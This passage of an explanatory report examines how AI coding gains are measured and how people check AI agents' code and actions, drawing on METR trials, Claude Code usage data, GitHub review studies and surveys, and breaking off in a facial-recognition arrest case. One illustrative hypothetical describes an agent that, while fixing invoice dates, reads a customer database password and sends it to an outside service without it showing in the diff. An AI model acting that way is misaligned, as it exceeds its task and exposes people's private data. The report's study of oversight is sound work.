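Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had left out tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Others submitted tasks but did not complete them when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one completed none of his no-AI tasks. If developers drop the longest no-AI tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is.

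Agents also made time harder to measure. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for forty minutes while it runs, then spends ten minutes checking the result. The task has taken fifteen minutes of her attention but fifty-five minutes in total. If she has three agents running at once, she may not know how much of her time to count toward each.

### How withheld tasks hide a gain

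A selection effect is the bias that results from leaving out certain people or tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The total saving is 6 × 10 + 4 × 60 = 300 minutes out of 1,000, or 30%. If she leaves the four tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

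The coin toss can't fix this, because it happens after she has chosen which tasks to submit. It makes the comparison among the six tasks fair but provides no information about the other four. A thousand developers who all behaved as she did would give a very precise estimate of 10%.

For this reason, METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the gain, and thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. The argument depends on AI being especially helpful with the tasks that developers withheld. Although the first trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps, it also showed that they were better at judging which tasks it would help with most, which is the only judgment the argument relies on.

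An outside analysis of the second trial, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a similar pattern. It estimated a speed-up of 6% for all developers together, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The withheld tasks therefore probably had larger savings than the submitted ones, though perhaps not as large as the developers thought. When TFD assumed that half of the data was missing and resembled the cases with the biggest gains, the estimate rose to about 20%, which shows how much selection could matter. TFD chose assumptions that favour a high figure and does not offer the 20% as a best guess.

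The change between the two trials can't all be credited to better tools. The second trial had different tasks, and only some of the original developers returned. Those who returned may also have lost some of their skill at working without AI, as Becker and colleagues suggested might have happened to long-term users in the first trial. If a task that used to take a developer 100 minutes by hand now takes her 120, and she finishes it in 100 with AI, she appears to be saving about 17% of her time, although she is no faster than she was before.

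### Refusing to work without AI

METR treated the refusals as a flaw in the experiment, but they are also evidence of how programmers work. Some of these developers no longer treated AI as an optional aid that they could put aside when necessary, which is how a manager may think of it. One said "my head's going to explode" if he did too much work the old way, and compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

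Nobody recruited for the earlier trial objected beforehand to working without AI, but one developer said afterwards that he was unlikely to take part again because he did not want to give up AI for half of his work. By the second trial, enough people felt this way to affect the results.

The blog post that corrected the 18% claim overstates how much developers rely on AI when it says they won't work without it. METR still found 57 people who agreed to work without AI on half their tasks, and it believes that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. A refusal also doesn't prove that AI makes someone faster. Most of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down on average. People may refuse because working without AI is slower or more tiring, or because they enjoy using it.

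It is also unclear how many of them could no longer program without AI. Someone who turns down $50 an hour to do so might accept $150, or might do it when the tool breaks down and a customer is waiting. A company whose emergency plan relies on people working without the tool would need to check whether they can, for example by having them do it for a day.

### Trials in 2026

METR has considered several ways to avoid these problems. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept a period without AI. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would remove some of the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer people might agree to take part. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from choosing what to submit, but the experiment would lose the variety of real work that made the first trial unusual.

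METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the last approach. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, two of Anthropic's models. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Counting only active time also partly addresses the difficulty of timing people while agents run.

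Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, so reluctance to work without it could not have kept people from taking part. For the same reason, the pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It compares two models on one task with a clear numerical goal. Much of the work in the 2025 trial had no such goal, since a reviewer also had to accept the style, tests and documentation.

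*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) compared 62 participants who used AI with 14 who did not, on programming tasks with a 25-minute limit. The AI users completed more of every part of the work. Those without AI reported more time pressure, effort and frustration, which fits what some METR participants said about the appeal of the tools. With only 14 people in the comparison group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The time limit left little time for the slow checking and rewriting that the 2025 recordings captured.

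## Logs, transcripts and repositories on how AI-written code is checked

METR's second trial had problems because some programmers would no longer work without AI. Studies of traces left by ordinary work avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI, and they can cover far more people. Anthropic, for example, analysed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of its coding agent, Claude Code. But these traces weren't designed to show whether a person had checked the code, and each kind leaves out part of the checking.

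| Trace | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Editor telemetry (usage data the software sends back) | Lines suggested and accepted, money spent, who used the tool and when | Whether the developer read the lines before accepting them |
| Agent transcripts | Instructions, commands and code changes in a session | Reading and testing outside the session, and work with other tools |
| Pull requests | Who commented, approved and merged, and when | Silent reading, and AI help that nobody labelled |
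| Release counts | How often a project ships a new version | How much each version contains, and whether it is any good |

A click on "approve" looks the same in the record whether the developer studied the change for twenty minutes or just wanted to dismiss the prompt. The click can also mean either action approval or code review. In action approval, a person lets an agent carry out a step, such as running a command. In code review, which comes later, someone decides whether to merge the finished change into the shared code. A developer can approve every command and still read all the code, so a high rate of action approval doesn't show that the code went unread.

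### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code originally asked users, by default, to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, which the company takes as a sign that many click by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because if 97 in 100 actions are harmless, a developer who reads every request carefully will also approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't agree to everything, though they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another.

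A test with planted commands is better evidence because the researchers knew which command should be refused. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have taken less care than people do on their own machines. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop within sessions, because the stakes were the same throughout. But testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

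By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without their approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

An earlier Anthropic study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users let the agent run without manual approval more often than newer users did. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew too. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* mentions top users who let the agent run for more than forty minutes.

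One interpretation is that experienced users have found they supervise better by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong than by approving each step. This would be sensible, since a person who has approved a hundred harmless commands has little attention left for the next one.

The same numbers could arise without better supervision. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but one who has turned the requests off has to interrupt it, so interruptions would rise even if both objected equally often. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who disliked working this way may have quit before they gained much experience. According to the study, manual approval was the default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste.

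In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic checking the default on several of its plans. Before then, users who worked without manual approval had usually chosen to do so. Now they may just have kept the default settings, so a researcher who compares logs from before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new default for growing trust.

### Who reviews a pull request

Most research on code review uses GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss one another's proposed changes, called pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had only AI reviewers, and the remaining 16% had some visible trace of human involvement.

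Much of this seems to reflect the projects rather than the agents. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with both agent and human authors, people took a visible part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work. Most of the other comments on agents' work counted as "human review", but that category included "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so even a visible comment doesn't show that somebody assessed the code.

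Newer data suggest that unreviewed agent work has become less common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the figure of about 14% for human pull requests. Habits may have changed, but the method of averaging also matters. This study calculated a rate for each project and then combined the rates, while Duma and colleagues pooled all the pull requests.

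Suppose one project merges 900 agent-written pull requests without review, and nine others each merge ten and review them all. Pooled across projects, 900 of the 990 pull requests are unreviewed, or 91%, which describes the typical pull request. The average of the ten projects' unreviewed rates is 10%, which describes the typical project.

A few prolific contributors can skew the results in the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

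By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers may have become less thorough, but the rate would also fall if they wrote the same number of comments on longer changes.

Some projects appear to choose which agent-written changes to review. Among projects that merge pull requests without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. The study suggests that people skip the changes they consider less risky. This saves time, but reviewers often rely on tests when they approve other code. If nobody reads an agent's test, later reviewers may rely on one that passes whatever the code does.

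Agents' pull requests also merge faster, possibly because reviewers neglect them, though *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that the changes may be smaller and more focused. In that study, pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. Some of those comments and rounds may have been used to steer the agent, a practice Duma and colleagues observed.

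*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the pull requests it studied, which people had written with AI, closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This is worrying because contributors who have written little of a project are the least likely to notice when AI has misunderstood it, though they may also pick the easiest jobs, which would justify a quicker look. Reviewers describe more caution than this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 61% of those surveyed said they required more evidence for AI-written code.

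### When the reviewer is an AI tool

AI tools now write many review comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 such comments in 341 large Python projects. Developers marked 71% of them as resolved. The rate was 72.9% for Copilot's comments, 67.2% for Cursor's and 54.8% for Codex's.

"Resolved" means that someone, or sometimes an AI agent, closed the discussion. A developer can do that without changing any code. Developers also acted on some comments without marking them resolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which developers had replied. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment, often with a word such as "Fixed".

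In other discussions, developers explained why they had rejected the suggestion. The most common reason, in 112 cases, was that the code was meant to be that way. In 67 cases the suggestion was wrong. One tool warned about a problem that the code already handled four lines above, and another flagged a grammatical error that wasn't there. These replies record informal checks, but only 1,056 of more than 15,000 unresolved comments got any reply. Nobody knows whether developers considered the rest and disagreed, or never read them.

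The best predictor of whether developers would act on a comment was whether it included a ready-made code change, which GitHub lets them apply directly. They acted less often on long, complex comments. A specific fix may show that the tool has understood the problem, but it is also the easiest kind of comment to accept without thinking. Cynthia and colleagues cite an earlier study by Goldman and colleagues in which 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved, almost the reverse of what Cynthia and colleagues found. The resolution rate evidently depends heavily on the tool and the setting.

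### More code for each reviewer

Reviewing code takes human time, so a tool that speeds up writing it can move the delay to the reviewers. The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers had the company's telemetry as well as its pull requests, so they could date each developer's first use of AI.

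Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of this was due to AI. The increase was 1.46-fold when He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their earlier output and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the average effect of adoption at 14% to 18%, but neither result was clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

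The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because the company had more developers. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
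| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The amount of work grew, which the percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. People wrote more reviews with comments, up from about 39 to 65, but the number of pull requests that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone approved it, while He and colleagues count an approval without comments as a human review. Under the stricter rule, human review at this company fell from about 39% to 21%.

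The company's records don't show a collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly. The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues also call essentially flat. An optimist could conclude that much of the old human review was unnecessary, or that AI reviewers catch the errors people used to catch. A reviewer who approves without comment may also have read the code and found that the AI reviewer had already raised all her points.

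A pessimist would say these measures are too coarse to detect the likely harm. Developers undo changes that quickly and obviously break something, but they seldom undo ones that make the code harder to understand or contain an undiscovered security hole. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because fewer people were checking what got merged. He and colleagues accept most of this and claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company was also an unusually favourable site, with unlimited access to AI tools and strong support from management.

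Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. The difference could come from a backlog in review and testing, longer code for the same job, or extra code that nobody needed. Projects may also release on a fixed schedule and put more into each version, in which case the number of releases understates the gain. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how long finished changes waited for review and what each release contained.

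### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Transcripts offer another way to estimate how much time AI saves. METR did this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. One model summarised each transcript but kept the code changes. A second model then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to do the successful part of the work without AI. METR told it to count failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents as zero.

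METR estimated the time each person spent by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and adding up those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was running several agents. METR then divided the estimated time without AI by this active time to get the time savings factor, which ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once. He wrote detailed plans so that agents could work alone for hours, and often had ten or more terminal sessions open. METR's first trial had developers do one task at a time, so it could not have measured any gain from working this way. But running several agents may lead people to take on less valuable work, so his higher factor doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain.

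METR regards the factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain. When METR compared the judging model with people on 34 transcripts, the model usually gave longer times, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of two or three. It also tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. Its estimates assumed a generic experienced engineer, but staff mostly did work they specialised in and would have finished sooner. Several staff members estimated their own savings, and all their estimates were below the transcript figure.

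The ten-minute windows probably add to the overestimate, because they miss silent checking. Suppose a developer gives an instruction at 10:00, reads the resulting code for half an hour, and types her next message at 10:36. Only two windows contain a message, so her 36 minutes count as 20. If the work would have taken 80 minutes by hand, the method gives a speedup of 4 times, when the true figure is about 2.2. The overestimate grows the longer she reads without sending a message. The method also leaves out the time a colleague spends reviewing the finished pull request.

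The limit is not strict because AI can also help with work outside Claude Code. Someone who saved even more time by using a chatbot for other tasks could gain more overall than her coding transcripts indicate, though METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff.

### Task substitution

The transcripts cover only the work people chose to do with the agent, and most people also do other things. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, which AI makes four times as fast, and four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so her overall speedup is 20 / 8 = 2.5 times.

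Even this may be too generous, because without AI she might never have attempted 16 hours' worth of coding. Task substitution is the shift toward tasks that a tool has made cheaper. In a note on the subject, METR (2026) distinguishes the gain on old tasks, which people would have done without AI, from the gain on the new tasks they choose once they have it. Under simplifying assumptions,

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

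Suppose the researcher used to spend four hours a day coding and four in meetings. With AI, the same coding would take one hour.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her old day's tasks | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1.6 times |
| Her new day's tasks | 16 + 4 = 20 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2.5 times |

Value rises by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.5, depending on how useful the extra coding is. METR illustrates this with a formula in which value is the square root of the product of two kinds of output. By that formula, if one kind rises from 4 to 16 and the other stays at 4, value doubles from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(16 × 4) = 8.

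METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it easy, such as building a polished tool that would be nice to have but that nobody would have built by hand. In a sample of eight pull requests by one METR employee, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. The inequality also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR's first trial gives reason to doubt this, and METR accepts that mistaken beliefs could reverse the order.

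Epoch AI, a research organisation, had three models judge 7,524 merged pull requests in the public repository for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, 41 core contributors produced code in a day that would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from about 1% in late 2025. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

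Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a standard economic model to estimate a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. His estimate assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

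Kwa lists reasons the true figure could be below 2. Researchers may be producing code that is barely useful, or writing it because they enjoy it. AI may also write more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for a figure near the middle of that range lowers one version of Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. Anthropic could use its own records to narrow that estimate further, for example by checking how much of the extra code anyone still uses a few months later.

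## Surveys on what workers say they check

A log can record that a developer approved a command but not whether she read it first, so researchers can use a survey to ask her. Surveys can also cover people whose work leaves few traces, such as a biologist who pastes a chatbot's code into her own script. The accuracy of the answers depends on how well people remember what they did and how candidly they report it.

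### Reviewing code and approving actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. When reviewing an agent's code, 63% said they compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs (the changed lines in each file), 38% relied on automated tests, and 21% relied on another developer. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

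Just over half of respondents (105 of 202) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Most of these careful reviewers (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that careful reviewers are also somewhat more careful when approving actions.

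Code review and action approval protect against different harms. A reviewer can reread the finished code or ask a colleague about it, and may catch a bug or security hole before it reaches users. A developer who approves an agent's action has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of a task. She may stop the agent from deleting data or exposing a password, which can happen without leaving any trace in the code.

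Suppose an agent is fixing the date format on an invoice. While testing the fix, it reads a file containing the customer database password and sends the contents to an outside service. The diff shows two changed lines, both correct, so a reviewer can't learn about the password from it. Conversely, a developer may check every command and still miss that the agent's new code lets one customer see another's invoices.

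The 61% figure counts anyone who often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share of all respondents who did this for a given type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If the share were 21% for every type, and people's habits with each type were independent, 1 − 0.79⁷, or about 81%, would do it for at least one. The actual figure for all respondents was 64%, so people who often approve one type without close review tend to do the same for others.

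Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible. They did not ask whether respondents had set up rules that let certain commands run without approval, a practice that Anthropic's usage data suggest is common. A developer who has allowed every command never sees an approval request, so she could truthfully answer that she never approves one without close review. The survey may miss some of the least supervised work.

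Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in answers about how much autonomy agents got, while differences between activities accounted for only 2%. On security work, 39% of respondents gave agents high autonomy, so a manager who assumes that everyone supervises agents more closely there would often be wrong.

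Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But these developers may also be more likely to notice and admit their own careless approvals, and a survey can't easily separate that from a real difference in behaviour.

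Respondents came from social media, personal referrals and Prolific, a site where people take surveys for pay, and could earn $6. The payment attracted many bad answers, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions. The discarded submissions included 251 finished in under 13 minutes and several from self-identified bots. One rejected answer began, "A strong survey response would be:". The main results went in the same direction in the Prolific group and the other group, which is reassuring, but both groups were volunteers willing to spend about 20 minutes on questions about coding agents.

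### What each check can catch

Scientists who write their own code often work without the tests and reviewers that software companies have. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts that these scientists, nearly all in the United States, gave in July and August 2025. Each described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. Most used ChatGPT rather than an agent.

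The table gives the share of accounts that mentioned each of seven checks and the kinds of error each check is likely to catch or miss. Many accounts mentioned more than one check.

| Check | Share | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | Crashes and error messages | Wrong results from code that runs |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% | Missing or impossible values | Wrong values that look plausible |
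| Reading the code | 19.4% | A wrong method, or a step nobody asked for | Faults in functions the reader doesn't know |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% | Wrong labels, odd trends | Data lost before plotting |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% | A wrong answer to that problem | Errors that arise only with other data |
| Running a test suite | 2.8% | Failures in the cases the tests cover | Cases nobody thought to test |
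| Asking another person | 2.0% | Assumptions the user never questioned | Anything the colleague doesn't look at |

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to merge two spreadsheets of patients, and the code drops everyone whose age is missing. It runs without an error, and the average blood pressure looks normal. She could catch the fault by counting the rows before and after, or by reading the code if she recognised the line that drops them. One respondent used a better method: making two tiny files for which the right answer was obvious and running the code on those first.

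Whether running the code is enough of a check depends on the task. Someone who asked for thicker lines on a graph can see whether they are thicker. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, the respondent mentioned no check except running the code. That is enough if the fault was a missing bracket, but if the AI got rid of the error message by skipping the rows that caused it, the code will run without errors while the problem remains.

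O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that bring in independent evidence, such as a hand calculation or another person's opinion, from those that rely only on the exchange between user and tool. Some respondents asked the AI to explain its code. This can help them understand it, but the explanation may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

The percentages are lower bounds, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people wrote. Anyone who looked at a plot must have run the code that drew it, but the researchers counted this only if the account mentioned it. Elsewhere in the survey, 28.7% of the same respondents said they regularly used unit tests (small automated tests of individual functions), ten times the share who mentioned a test suite in their account. Perhaps the AI tasks were too small to need one, or people left their tests out of their accounts, or they overstated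 their usual habits. The form of the question probably matters too. Wu and colleagues gave developers a list, which can remind people of checks they would otherwise forget but can also encourage them to tick answers that sound respectable.

Respondents who named more kinds of check were no more confident that they could evaluate the tool's output. Respondents tended to be more confident if they trusted the tool or believed they could do the task alone. More experienced programmers were also more confident, but they did not report more checks. A supervisor who asks a student whether she is sure about AI-written code may therefore learn mostly how much the student trusts the tool.

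### Developers' stated and observed care

Watching people work just after they describe their habits is one way to test self-reports. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then observed 14 of them doing a programming task with Gemini, Google's AI model. In the interviews, one developer compared AI to a junior colleague whom he trusted, "but not 100%", and said he read its code before running it. Most developers gave AI a middling score for trust.

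None of the 14 mentioned security in their first instruction to the tool, and only two caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. One saw that the AI's code took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could change someone else's profile by altering the request. The other finished the task and then asked the tool whether any security concerns remained, which brought up a kind of attack he had not considered. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI predicted who would catch a problem.

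The interview had just reminded everyone of security, which should have made them more careful than usual, but they also knew the code would never reach real users, which may have made them less careful. One developer was satisfied with the result but said he wouldn't be "in actual job life". Because the study had only 14 participants and the stakes were low, it can't show how large the gap is between what developers say and what they do at work. It shows only that a sincere description of careful habits is weak evidence of what someone will do next.

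Some developers did take precautions, though, that a standard questionnaire might not cover. After an agent repeatedly made changes he did not want, one developer removed its permission to write files. Another wrote a configuration file to restrict the agent before starting the task. Bappy and colleagues found that developers had devised such measures themselves, without guidance from their employers.

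People may also be unaware of a habit until they have to describe it. One scientist in O'Brien's survey reported usually reading the code only after seeing whether it worked, and added, "so I guess I am frequently running untested code". Ticking a box marked "I read the code" would have been truthful but would have omitted the more important fact that this scientist usually ran the code first.

### Claims about speed and value

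METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Some may have forgotten time they spent checking, which would inflate the figure, just as checking that leaves no trace in transcripts inflates METR's estimates from them. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. METR expected a difference because of task substitution, which tends to raise speed more than value.

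METR asked about value in three ways, including how long it would take to produce equally valuable work without AI and what fraction of the value would remain without it. The answers to these two questions should be consistent, since someone who would need two months without AI to equal last month's work would produce half as much value in one month. But the answers differed noticeably, so many respondents probably had no firm figure in mind.

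METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew best how badly developers in METR's first trial had misjudged the effect of AI. METR leans slightly toward thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, though they may have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

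Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. About 70% of participants received payment, averaging $200, which may have brought in some less enthusiastic people. Even so, roughly two-thirds of respondents triggered at least one data-quality warning, most often because their breakdown of working time was logically impossible. METR removed only the ten worst cases.

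METR (2026) still plans to use questionnaires and is optimistic that choosing the questions carefully will help. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much value employees have gained. Managers may be good judges of what work is worth, but they mostly see the finished product, so they are unlikely to know how anyone checked it.

### Checks that lead nowhere

Unlike developers, who can reject code they don't like, some workers have no power to reject an AI system's output. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people in healthcare, finance and management at their workplaces, where they also demonstrated the systems they used.

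The six doctors could check a tool's suggestion and overrule it as part of their normal work. One radiologist wanted the tool to warn him when something about a scan, such as the thickness of its slices, made the result less reliable. He would then have known which results needed a closer look.

The five finance workers had to explain loan decisions that a system had made. Two branch managers described applicants who had gone bankrupt because of medical insurance problems or a natural disaster. They thought the system had missed important context, but it gave them few ways to add this or record an exception. A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, one approved and one refused, and he could only tell the customer that he didn't know why. If bankers said in a survey that they rarely checked the system's decisions, it might be because they had learned that checking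 changed nothing.

In management, people could depart from the system's advice, but a recruiting director said that anyone who did had to explain themselves to the team, while following the advice took little explanation. This discourages checking, because a person who finds a problem then has to defend a different choice.

A crew member at a restaurant chain said that when someone came to check whether staff were following the scheduling system, they followed it for a while, and then "eventually, we just go back to what we want". Staff who answered a questionnaire just after such a visit could honestly report that they followed the schedule. A supply-chain analyst complained that people who ignored his company's system disrupted everyone else's work. A workaround that is convenient for one person may make work harder for a colleague who depends on the plan.

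Lee, Lee and Mutlu conducted sixteen interviews with people recruited through university mailing lists and flyers. Interviews can reveal reasons for checking or not checking that a questionnaire would miss, but sixteen are too few to show how common those reasons are.

### Using tools the employer has not approved

Workers can also use their own AI tools instead of the official system, a practice often called "shadow AI". This is a workaround when something blocks the approved route, for instance if the company has bought no assistant or bought one that does the job badly. If the employer has neither a tool nor a rule, an employee who uses a personal chatbot is filling a gap rather than departing from a procedure.

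Many figures on unofficial AI use come from companies that sell security products and gain from alarming results. The most useful independent evidence is an MIT study described by Fortune (2025). Only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI language models, but employees at over 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. These figures suggest that unofficial use is widespread across companies. They don't show how many workers do it, because a company with a few regular users counts as much as one where everyone is a regular user.

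The study drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders, and public information about AI projects. Fortune's article describes this activity as often invisible to IT departments and top executives, which makes senior leaders a poor source on how much of it goes on.

HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports an online poll of 1,020 employees in May 2026, in which 76% had used AI tools they found for themselves. In the same poll, 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free, public ones. Many of them may have broken no rule, so the 76% figure doesn't measure unsanctioned use, despite the title. The poll is better evidence of a shortage of official tools and guidance than of rule-breaking.

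People who know they are breaking a rule have reason to hide it. Some of the students Alcaras and Ricci followed under-reported their chatbot use because they worried about what colleagues would think, and a formal ban would add the fear of discipline. Secrecy also makes checking harder, since an employee can't easily ask a colleague to look over a chatbot's answer without revealing where it came from.

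A better estimate would need a sample that doesn't depend on who volunteers. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos used one in March 2026, when they surveyed 2,021 American adults recruited from randomly drawn addresses. They found that about half of employed AI users used AI for work. Researchers could ask a sample like this whether the employer had supplied the tool, allowed it, banned it or said nothing. The answers would distinguish people working around a ban from those whose employer has never given them a rule.

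## Incident reports in which practice had departed from the written rule

People seldom admit in a survey that they broke a rule at work, but a lawsuit or an outage can make the details public. Lawyers question detectives under oath, reporters obtain arrest files, and companies publish statements in their own defence. These sources can show, step by step, how staff came to break the rule. But they cover only cases that ended badly, and most of the people who supply the facts have money or a reputation at stake.

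### Face matches that became arrests

Facial-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the closest matches. If the culprit isn't in the database, every match is wrong. Many police departments therefore have a written rule that a match is only an investigative lead and that officers need other evidence before they make an arrest.

St. Louis had such a policy, which described matches as "nonscientific". The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how Detective Matthew Shute used the software after two men beat a security guard at a train station. The image he searched with came from a blurry video and showed a man whose hood and mask hid much of his face. One of the matches was Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the station. The guard had a brain injury and told police he remembered very little. He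 first rejected Gatlin's photograph when shown six, and chose it only after another detective urged him to picture the men in a stocking cap.

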